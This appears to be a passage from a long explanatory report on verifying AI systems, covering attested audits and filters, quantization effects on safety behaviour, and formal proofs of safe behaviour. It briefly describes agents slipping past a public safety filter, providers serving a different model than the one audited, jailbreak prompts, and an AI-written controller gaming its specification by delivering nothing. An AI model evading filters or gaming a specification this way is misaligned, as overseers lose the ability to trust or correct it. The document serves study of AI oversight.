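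The same approach could help show how an AI system has performed in use. Several hospitals could sign their confirmed diagnoses, and a proof could show, without exposing any patient's file, how often version 4.2's diagnoses had differed from them. The count would measure performance on real patients, but only those the system had already seen.

### What supporters claim about behaviour

Some companies promise more than this evidence can deliver. Lagrange advertises its proof system, DeepProve, as a foundation for "proving the correctness of AI outputs". "Correctness" could mean that the model computed its output correctly or that the output is true, and DeepProve can show only the first. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, DeepProve can show that the model computed this answer correctly, even though the capital is Canberra. The research paper behind the product, *DeepProve*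 (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), has the more exact phrase "verifiable inference" in its title.

Anthropic states that a provider using FlashProve can commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. It adds that such proofs could be one of several tools for checking whether developers comply with rules on the pace of AI development. It does not claim that a proved response is true or harmless.

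Careful supporters expect proof to help with behaviour indirectly. It lets people check that the model they are using is the one that was tested, and a provider has less reason to swap models if it knows customers can detect the change. Proof also helps after an accident. If a misread scan harms a patient, a stored proof can establish that version 4.2 produced the reading, so the maker cannot blame a reseller for running a different model.

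## The case for binding test results and safeguards to the model in use

Suppose a hospital has a valid proof that version 4.2 of its scan reader produced this morning's readings. If nobody has tested version 4.2, the proof gives the hospital no reason to believe the readings. Several research groups have therefore built systems that attach a test result or a safeguard, such as a filter, to the proof of which model ran.

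Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) make this case in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. A claim such as "this model refuses dangerous requests" asserts both that somebody tested a particular configuration and it refused, and that people who later use the model under the same name will reach that configuration. If the configuration behind the name has changed, the test result may still be true of some configuration, but nobody can tell which one. They call such a claim "unbound".

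This happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. An update made the model unusually agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Regulators had a similar problem at the end of that year, when reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. It is still unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as a fix.

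Developers often try to avoid such surprises by asking for a dated version of a model, which the provider describes as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether an outsider could confirm this, using a short code that OpenAI's older interface returns with each reply and that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt, with fixed settings, to six model names, four of them dated, and collected 69,600 codes. The steadiest name returned 37 different codes, the most common of which came with only 18.8 percent of replies. The least steady returned 223. OpenAI does not publish what goes into the code, and a new one may reflect a different server rather than a different model, so the codes can't show whether a model's behaviour changed or stayed the same.

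A configuration includes more than the weights. Ristea and Mavroudis also count the hidden instructions, the safety filters, the documents the model can search and the serving software, since a change to any of these can change the answers. A proof that covers only the weights would remain valid even if the provider removed a filter. They recommend running the whole service in a TEE, whose attestation changes when any measured part of the configuration does.

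### Verifiable property cards

Many developers publish a "model card" with each model, a short document that lists its test scores, intended uses and known weaknesses. Readers have to take the developer's word for the scores. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, replace the developer's word with an attestation. A small program inside a TEE loads the model M and a test set D, runs the test, and has the hardware sign three things together:

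Sign( hash(M), hash(D), accuracy )

After the developer puts the model into service, a similar program runs it on a user's input I, obtains the output O, and produces another signed record:

Sign( hash(M), hash(I), hash(O) )

Both records contain the hash of M, so a user who checks that the hashes match can conclude that the model behind this answer obtained that score. Here, an identity claim joins a process claim to a test claim. A signed record that a particular training program produced M from a particular dataset can extend the chain back to training.

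The signed score is only as informative as the test set. A developer could attest 99 percent accuracy on a hundred easy questions, and the signature would still be valid. Duddu and colleagues therefore expect an outside body to certify the test set by signing a statement about its hash. They point out a similar gap in training. An attestation can show that a developer ran a program for differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person's record, but a bug in the program would not invalidate the attestation.

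A chain also breaks wherever two hashes fail to match, which can happen for innocent reasons. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes a developer who attests the proportions of men and women in a dataset, then cleans the data before training on it. The cleaned data has a different hash, so nothing connects the attested proportions to the trained model. The developer needs an extra attestation showing that a known program turned one dataset into the other.

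Duddu and colleagues tested their system on small models that classify tables, photographs and film reviews. Attesting a model's accuracy added at most 0.35 percent to the running time. The relative overhead was higher for single answers, because the smallest model took less than a millisecond to answer and the hardware took about 29 milliseconds to attest. To reduce this overhead, the team had the protected program create its own signing key when it starts. The hardware attests that key once, and the program then signs each answer with it. This cut the overhead for the smallest model from about 30 milliseconds to less than one.

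*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models running on a protected Nvidia H100. The main difficulty was that the datasets often do not fit into protected memory. If the data stays on an ordinary disk, the machine's operator can give the program one set of records while it computes the hash and another while it trains. To prevent this, the program hashes each record as it uses it and multiplies the results together as very large numbers. A product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so the program can read the records in random order, as training usually requires, and still produce a value that others can check. It hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, which stops the operator from substituting record 12 for record 7.

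They measured the added running time on three language models with about 4 to 8 billion weights. When the models took a standard multiple-choice test, hashing and attestation accounted for at most 2.5 percent of the running time with the questions in protected memory, and at most about 11 percent with the questions on disk. For Llama-3.1-8B, a chat of 50 questions took 256 seconds with attestation and 227 without. Hashing the model and the other inputs took 28 seconds, so the added time would be nearly the same in a longer chat.

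### Attestable Audits

A property card is enough if the developer is willing to run the test. In a safety audit, the parties trust each other less. The model's provider does not want to hand over the weights, the auditor does not want the provider to see the questions in advance, and the user has no reason to trust either party's computers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for this situation, which begins after the auditor and a regulator have agreed on the audit's code and questions.

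1. **Prepare the model.** This step is optional. A protected machine starts from a published software image, creates a pair of keys, and issues an attestation that contains the public key. The provider checks the attestation and uses the key to encrypt the model, so that only this machine can read it. The machine compresses the model by rounding its weights, hashes both versions, and publishes a signed statement that the small version came from the large one.
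2. **Run the audit.** The provider sends the encrypted model to a fresh protected machine, and the auditor sends the encrypted code and questions. The machine runs the audit in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the auditor's code nor the model can interfere with the measurements. Only a single overall result, R, comes out.
3. **Publish the result.** The machine signs a statement that ties R to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
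4. **Attach the result to each answer.** A protected machine that serves users fetches the signed statements from the log. When the provider loads a model, the machine compares its hash with those in the statements and stops if none matches. A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and R.

The comparison in step 4 catches honest mistakes as well as fraud, for example when an engineer deploys the wrong version. If an audited model gives a dangerous answer, the user can also show the regulator the attestation as evidence that the audit missed a problem, and the provider cannot claim that a different model wrote the answer.

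Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. To fit the available memory, they used a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the 4-bit model outside the enclave on the same number of processor cores, and the original model on an ordinary GPU.

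| | Protected, 4-bit | Unprotected, 4-bit | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At 1.84 tokens a second, a 300-word answer takes more than three and a half minutes. The paper's cost figure, 21.7 times that of a GPU, is for the unprotected processor ($2.61 against $0.12). Protection more than doubles that cost, so an answer from the protected processor costs about 48 times as much as one from the GPU.

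Most of this overhead comes from running without a GPU, which newer hardware makes unnecessary. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that turning on the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 reduced a language model's throughput by 4 to 8 percent. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a loss of 1 to 3 percent on the later Blackwell chips if engineers configure the software well, although standard settings can raise it to 30 or 40 percent. Overhead is therefore no longer a strong argument against attested audits, at least for models that fit on the available protected GPUs.

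Availability is a bigger obstacle. *Beyond Training* notes that Google and Amazon both rent out protected machines, but that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, which businesses use to access large models, don't offer attested answers. An auditor could attest a result for a model on one of these services, but users still couldn't carry out step 4.

The published toxicity rate of 2.4 percent means 12 bad replies in 500. With so few, the model's true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4 percent. The attestation guarantees that nobody altered the count, but it doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

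### Auditing one version and serving another

A more serious problem is that the optional first step in Attestable Audits allows a provider to audit the compressed model, which is cheaper, and then serve the full one. Schnabl and colleagues describe the signed link between the two as a way to convince others that the audit is "a valid approximation". But the link shows only that one set of weights came from the other, not that the two models behave alike. Recent experiments suggest that they sometimes do not.

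Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of six small models and various levels and methods of compression. Engineers usually check a compressed model by measuring the quality of its writing. In nine of the combinations, quality held steady or improved after compression, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of those nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods.

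These results show the risk of auditing the full model and serving a compressed copy. The reverse is also risky when the compressed copy behaves better than the original. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. The original complied with 45.0 percent of them and a 4-bit copy with 34.8 percent. A provider could audit the copy, publish the 34.8 percent figure, and serve the original, while producing a valid attestation at every step.

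Another of Kaya's models, Qwen2.5-3B, moved in the opposite direction. When Kaya forced the original and the 4-bit copy to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, an automated judge found that the original continued into harmful content in 18.0 percent of cases and the copy in 24.2 percent. These shifts depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, not the number of bits. Random changes to the weights that were as large as the rounding errors had almost no effect on average, and a different 4-bit format, from the program llama.cpp, changed neither model noticeably.

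Schnabl and colleagues also used llama.cpp, so the gap in their prototype may well be small. Confirming this requires running the same audit on the full model, and a provider that can do that no longer needs the approximation. The procedure also allows a simpler option, which is to serve exactly the file that the auditor tested. With protected GPUs, this file can be the full model. If the provider serves a different file, users should read the log entry as a test result for a model closely related to the one that answers them.

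### Tests that the developer cannot see

If a developer sees the questions before an audit, those questions can end up in the model's training data, even by accident. The model may then do well on the audit without having improved at anything else. When the weights are public, auditors can easily protect their questions by downloading the model and testing it on their own machines. With a secret model, they normally have to send the questions to the developer's servers.

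*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported a trial in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered secret questions on a protected H100. Some of the questions, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had ever processed them. A second set, from Singapore's AI safety institute, tested for harmful content in a Singaporean context. Google supplied the weights and the evaluators supplied the questions, and the design kept each side from reading the other's material. The method had previously had only a token trial, in 2024, with five questions and the very old model GPT-2.

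The code was the hard part because each side may need to run programs it would rather not show, and a hidden program could copy the questions out of the machine. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if the machine confirms that those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data anywhere. For example, a blacked-out part could multiply matrices but not open a network connection.

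The trial did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only listed functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI, the institute that ran the AILuminate test, accepted some code it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI relied partly on Google for assurance that Google could not see the questions. Still, the trial protected the questions much better than sending them in plain text to Google's ordinary servers would have. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles to such tests than computing costs.

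The procedure ends when the evaluators receive the score and the machine shuts down. It covers the second step of Attestable Audits, for a commercial model and with a stronger test, but it doesn't cover the last step, so someone who uses Gemini the next day receives no evidence that the tested weights produced the answer.

### Attaching a safeguard

Every time a developer changes a model, even to improve it, its hash changes and the old audit no longer applies. People who build AI agents may adjust the agents' instructions and tools every day, which could require repeated audits. Proof-of-Guardrail, the remote attestation system by Jin and colleagues described earlier, avoids this by binding the answer to a fixed safeguard instead. The developer can change the agent freely, as long as a public filter checks what it does.

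A public program filters every message to or from the private agent, along with the agent's requests to use tools. Jin and colleagues put an agent on Telegram, where anyone chatting with it could ask for proof that the filter had checked a reply. The setup added a modest delay. The protected machine cost 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for an ordinary machine that could run the same agent, but that is still only about $140 a month.

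The attestation covers the wrapper, but in this experiment the filter's model, Llama Guard 3, ran outside it. The wrapper sent each text to the model through OpenRouter. The proof can establish that the wrapper requested a verdict and acted on it. To be sure that the verdict came from Llama Guard 3, the user has to trust the provider that returned it or ask that provider for an attestation too.

The filter's accuracy limits how useful the proof is. Llama Guard 3 caught 54 percent of the unsafe examples and let through 89 percent of the safe ones. If 100 of an agent's 1,000 replies are unsafe, about 46 of them would reach the user with a valid proof attached, along with 801 of the 900 safe replies. About 5.4 percent of the replies that get through would then be unsafe, compared with 10 percent if the developer had quietly left the filter out. A user who checks the proof can count on this improvement,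 but the proof can't prevent the filter from missing unsafe replies.

Even this calculation assumes an honest developer, since a dishonest one can learn to get past the public filter. Jin and colleagues give the example of an agent for financial news that misleads its readers and presents a valid proof each time. If the hidden agent can run commands inside the protected machine, it might bypass the filter, so they suggest accepting only agents that consist of written instructions. Because of these cases, they warn against calling the system a proof of safety. They advise users to insist on filters that the research community considers best practice, so people still have to judge how good a filter is.

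*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret, because applicants would otherwise write to please the model. But rejected applicants may suspect that the agency used other rules or left out part of their proposal. Under the proposal, a protected machine signs a record that links the submitted file, the cleaned-up text that the model read, the model, the rules and the scores. An appeal board can use this record to check that the agency followed its declared procedure, without publishing the rules. However, the attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

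### How much an attested pass is worth

An example with invented numbers can show how the quality of an audit and the strength of the attestation combine. Suppose that 1,000 scan readers are on the market and that half of them are safe. An audit passes 95 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the unsafe ones. Suppose also that 30 percent of the companies with unsafe products would cheat if they could, either by forging the result or by submitting a better model than the one they sell, and that cheating always works.

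Without attestation, 475 of the 500 safe products pass. Among the 500 unsafe ones, 150 pass by cheating, and 70 of the remaining 350 pass because the audit misses their faults. In total, 695 products pass and 475 of them are safe, so a hospital that picks one of these products can be 68 percent confident that it is safe.

Now suppose that every result comes with an attestation, that every reading comes with proof that the audited model produced it, and that nobody can break either. The 150 cheats must submit their real products to the audit, and 30 of them still pass. The number of unsafe products that pass falls from 220 to 100. The hospital now chooses from 575 products, of which 475 are safe, so its confidence rises to 83 percent.

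The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem. If c is the share of unsafe products whose makers cheat, a pass multiplies the odds that a product is safe by

0.95 / (c + (1 − c) × 0.20)

With c = 0.3, the multiplier is about 2.2. Attestation can reduce c, and at c = 0 the multiplier reaches 4.75, which turns even odds into a probability of 83 percent. Attestation cannot raise the multiplier further because the remaining 100 unsafe products genuinely passed the audit, so the evidence can be only as strong as the audit itself.

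To get beyond 83 percent, the hospital needs a better audit. Secret questions might help, as they make it harder for an unsafe model to pass by having seen the test. If a better audit passed only 5 percent of unsafe products, an attested pass would justify 95 percent confidence. Without attestation, the same audit would justify only 74 percent, since the 150 cheats would still get through. Attestation therefore raises confidence more when the audit is better, by 21 points here compared with 15 before.

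Attestation adds little when few companies cheat. If 2 percent of companies with unsafe products cheated, a pass in the original audit would already justify 81 percent confidence, and attestation would add about one percentage point. If the audit passed unsafe products as often as safe ones, an attested pass would leave the hospital's confidence at its initial 50 percent.

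## The case for proving safe behaviour mathematically

In the invented market of 1,000 scan readers, attestation could not raise the hospital's confidence above 83 percent, because 100 unsafe products had genuinely passed an audit that missed their faults. A better audit would miss fewer faults, but any test covers only the inputs tried. Some researchers therefore want to prove mathematically that a system will stay within stated limits on every input it could receive.

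Proponents use formal verification. Engineers describe a program and a requirement in a language with exact rules, then prove that the program meets the requirement, as a mathematician would prove a theorem. FlashProve's proofs, by contrast, concern only which model produced a reply.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Their argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but a program checking it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For one widely used proof language, 300 lines of Python are enough to do this. The checker will reject an invalid step even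 if a deceptive AI wrote it, so people can use a proof from an AI they do not trust.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*, apply this idea to single answers. A model's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct, so they train "self-proving" models, which follow each answer with a proof of its correctness. A fixed checking program may query the model before accepting the answer. The trained model gives a correct answer and proves it on most inputs. The checker has only a tiny chance of accepting a wrong answer on any input, no matter which model produced it.

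An earlier version of the work, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, describes a model that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose such a model answers 18 for the numbers 252 and 198. It can add three facts as a proof:

- 252 = 14 × 18
- 198 = 11 × 18
- 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

The first two lines show that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of the last line, and therefore 18. So no common divisor is larger than 18. Anyone with a calculator can check this without knowing how the model found its answer.

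The method works for greatest common divisors because mathematicians have defined them exactly. Nobody can write a similar checker for "this shadow is a tumour", because the answer depends on the patient's tissue, which the scan records only imperfectly.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proofs much more widely. They build on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. With this method, a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. Under their proposal, powerful chips would run only code that has such a proof, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would not operate without one.

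They expect most of the resulting programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods and then rewrite them as ordinary code. They divide this work into four steps: discover the method, write the specification, write code that meets it, and prove that the code does so. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. They wanted people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

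### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof that a program is safe for patients or traffic must cover how the program's output affects them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically what the AI's output could cause. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

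Proponents of mathematical safety proofs argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Proponents compare AI today to early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

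The scheme allows different degrees of rigour. A world model might be a simulator that nobody can inspect, a set of equations that experts have audited, or a model proved to follow from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to an account of everything people might want. The verifier may prove that a failure is impossible, or only that its probability is below 1 percent.

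Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a proof over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent if ε is one in 1,000, and 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million. Somebody has to estimate ε, usually from experience, so the guarantee still depends partly on observation.

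### A dose limit that can be proved

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system decide when a pump should give a patient a painkiller, up to a limit of 40 milligrams per treatment. Engineers place a short program between the AI and the pump. The AI sends requests in whole milligrams, and the program handles each request r as follows:

```
given = 0
for each request r:
    if 0 < r and r <= 40 - given:
        pump r milligrams
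        given = given + r
    otherwise:
        pump nothing
```

The specification is that the total amount the program orders never exceeds 40 milligrams. The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, the total is 0, which is below the limit.
2. Suppose the total is at most 40 before some request. If the program refuses the request, the total stays the same. If it accepts, then r is at most 40 − given, so the new total, given + r, is at most 40.
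3. The total is therefore within the limit after one request, and so after two, and so on for any number of requests.

The proof requires no assumptions about the AI, which could be faulty or malicious, and nobody has to examine its weights. The result is a genuine claim about behaviour because it covers sequences of requests that nobody has tried.

But suppose the engineers leave out the check that r is positive, and the AI requests 40, then −40, then 40 again. The program's counter ends at 40, but the pump cannot draw the drug back out of the patient, so it delivers 80 milligrams. An engineer could still prove that the counter never exceeds 40, but the proof would not limit how much of the drug the patient receives.

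The proof must also use the computer's arithmetic. If the engineers had written the second check as "given + r <= 40", a very large r could make the sum overflow on some processors and come out negative, and the program would then accept the request. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool, makes a similar point about neural networks in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Computers store a network's weights as rounded numbers, so a proof based on exact real numbers may not apply to the network.

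### Where the proof of "no harm" fails

Now suppose the hospital wants a proof that the same program never harms a patient. As before, the engineers can first assume that the patient is unharmed at the start. For step 2, they suppose the patient is unharmed before a request and try to show that the patient is still unharmed afterwards.

This step fails because no line of the program establishes that the patient is unharmed. In the first proof, step 2 needed only that the new total was at most 40, which the program's own check established. To continue here, the engineers would have to add the premise that no patient is harmed by 40 milligrams or less. This is a claim about human bodies, and it is false for a patient who took a strong sedative before coming to hospital. The other branch also fails, because a patient whose request is refused may be left in severe pain, even though the total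 stays the same.

A world model can close part of the gap. Suppose the drug spreads evenly through at least 20 litres of body fluid, and the patient starts with none in their body. The body can only remove the drug, so its concentration can never exceed 40 ÷ 20 = 2 milligrams per litre. If the drug becomes toxic at 2.5 milligrams per litre, the engineers can prove that the pump never causes a toxic concentration without knowing how fast the patient's kidneys work.

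Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, calls such a model a "sound overapproximation" in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model may be vague, as long as everything it rules out is impossible. But its assumptions have to be true of the patient. In a small child with 12 litres of fluid, the same dose could reach 3.3 milligrams per litre.

Even with an accurate model, the engineers still have to show that keeping the concentration below 2.5 keeps the patient unharmed. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties with this step. Physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases, such as whether an hour of confusion is a harm if it is a side effect of relieving pain. The hospital could define harm as a concentration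 above 2.5, and then the proof would succeed. But the proof would cover only concentrations, so a patient who was allergic to the drug could die even though the system met its specification.

Their own examples also show the difference. They describe writing specifications for medical-device software as routine. For an AI that diagnoses disease, they propose a model of the human body and a specification that the system "precisely diagnose diseases based on the presenting symptoms". That is a reasonable goal, but nobody has turned it into a formula a verifier could use.

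System A, the scan reader, misreads one scan in 10,000. That is good enough for the hospital, but it rules out a proof that the system never misreads a scan. The hospital would instead need a proof that the error rate will be low among future patients, which would require a mathematical description of those patients and their scans.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, whose criticisms Ammann quotes and answers, argues that proofs about AI in the physical world will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations of it". His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in its onboard software would not cause a failure. They did not prove that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson adds that predicting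 how a physical system will behave requires detailed data about its starting state, which people often cannot collect.

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but says of the guaranteed-safe scheme that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Someone now has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Existing tools for proving things about a model's weights are far from able to handle even a few billion of them.

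The disagreement is clearest over DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems for designing biological molecules to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not even know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Ammann thinks a less exact model could rule out infection. A verifier could compare every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious filter. Ammann concedes the test is too hard for current technology. It would also cover only one route to harm, so it would prove much less than "safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest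 an easier target, a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This target is closer to the dose limit because engineers can write down the list.

Ammann's general reply is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so people can examine them. Engineers can also add a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens. If the two diverge, a simpler backup controller takes over. In one such design, the verifier only has to prove, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still return the system to a safe state, rather than that the AI always acts safely.

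This reply is convincing for an electricity grid, where engineers understand the equipment and can often fall back on a cautious mode. It is weaker where the first mistake cannot be undone, as with a fatal dose. Ammann also accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing neural networks, whose weights can't be verified, with ordinary code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code can compete at the tasks machine learning does best. Reading scans is probably one of those tasks, so a hospital that insisted on fully verified code might get a worse scan reader. A small verified program around an unverified network, like the one that limits the painkiller, avoids this trade-off but can enforce only rules that somebody can write down.

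Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic authentication. In the painkiller example, the hospital would need the hash of the verified program and an attestation that the pump's controller had loaded that program. A proof of behaviour still depends on identity and process claims.

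### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, can seem to make it impossible to prove safe behaviour mathematically. It concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program would ever exceed the dose limit by ordering more than 40 milligrams. For any program P, we could build a new program that first runs P without letting it control the pump and then, if P finishes, orders 41 milligrams. The new program breaks the limit if and only if P finishes, so the tool could tell, for every program, whether it finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the tool cannot exist.

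The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and the three-step proof above is valid. It also allows a verifier that never accepts an unsafe program but sometimes answers "don't know". A hospital can refuse to run any program that gets this answer, including some that are safe. Proof-carrying code works this way. The author has to supply a proof, and the machine rejects programs that arrive without one. Engineers can make verification more likely to succeed by writing simple programs with it in mind, or by using languages in which every program is certain to finish.

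Rice's theorem does not apply to a neural network that reads scans of a fixed size and always stops after a fixed number of operations. Such a network has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle a computer could try them all. In practice there are far too many, since the number of possible scans of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 2.4 million digits. The theorem does become relevant when an AI agent can write and run its own programs, because a verifier would then have to account for whatever programs the agent wrote.

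### Certified robustness

Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks without trying every input. One example is certified robustness, a guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change the network's answer. It protects against adversarial examples, such as an image that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network misclassify it.

A toy scan reader with three pixels shows how such a proof works. It computes the score

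2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 1

and reports a tumour if the score is above zero. For a scan with the pixel values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is −0.8, so the answer is "no tumour". If an attacker changes each pixel by at most 0.1, the score can rise by at most 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6. It therefore stays at −0.2 or below, and the answer cannot change. For larger networks, verification tools calculate similar bounds layer by layer.

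The theorem is true, but it covers less than the word "robustness" suggests. If the patient does have a tumour, the reader's answer is wrong, and the proof guarantees the same wrong answer for every similar scan. The proof does not cover an attacker who changes one pixel by 0.2, or a new scanner that makes the whole image brighter. It also applies only to this scan and its close neighbours, so the next patient's scan needs a new calculation.

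Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that people's expectations of a "guaranteed" robustness claim can create a security risk. They also find that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. A hospital that saw "certified robust" on a product might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that somebody had proved the product's diagnoses reliable.

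### The programmes in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which also funds Kleppmann's centre, has run a programme called Safeguarded AI since 2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers".

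The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it stopped selecting teams to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the updated plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for that work will instead go towards tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

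The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall to protect connections between parts of the power grid or water system. There is good evidence that verification can work in this field. In an earlier American programme, formally verified software, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter.

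ARIA says it chose the new focus because the threat is urgent and software provides faster feedback. Security requirements are also easier to specify clearly. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. No one has an equally clear formula for a safe conversation or a good diagnosis.

### What AI-written proofs change

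Until recently, one of the best objections to formal verification was the amount of work it required. Experts had to write most proofs by hand, and the effort grew quickly with program size. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gives this as the reason verified software remains rare in ordinary products.

AI has weakened this objection considerably. Yao gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model 423 specifications written in Lean and asked it to write programs and prove that they met the specifications. It succeeded on 95 percent of the tasks when allowed up to 50 attempts and corrections on each. These were benchmark problems, and Yao calls for harder ones drawn from modern code.

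Much larger proofs are also possible. In 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Teams of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the task to take years.

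This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that people can rely on a proof without trusting its author. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines, because Lean checks them. People still have to confirm that the proof is of the right theorem. That was easy here, because the theorem fits on one line and Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, already contained a statement of it. A program confirmed that the two statements matched.

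No reference statement defines what "This system never harms a patient" means, and a longer proof cannot supply one. Proofs that are easy to produce may even make a poor specification more dangerous. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write a pump controller and prove that it never delivers more than 40 milligrams. The easiest solution is a program that never delivers anything, which passes the proof checker but leaves the patient without pain relief. The hospital could also require the pump to deliver every request that fits within the limit, but then the controller would deliver all 40 milligrams in one second if an AI ordered it. A limit on the delivery rate would prevent this, but someone would have to think to include it.

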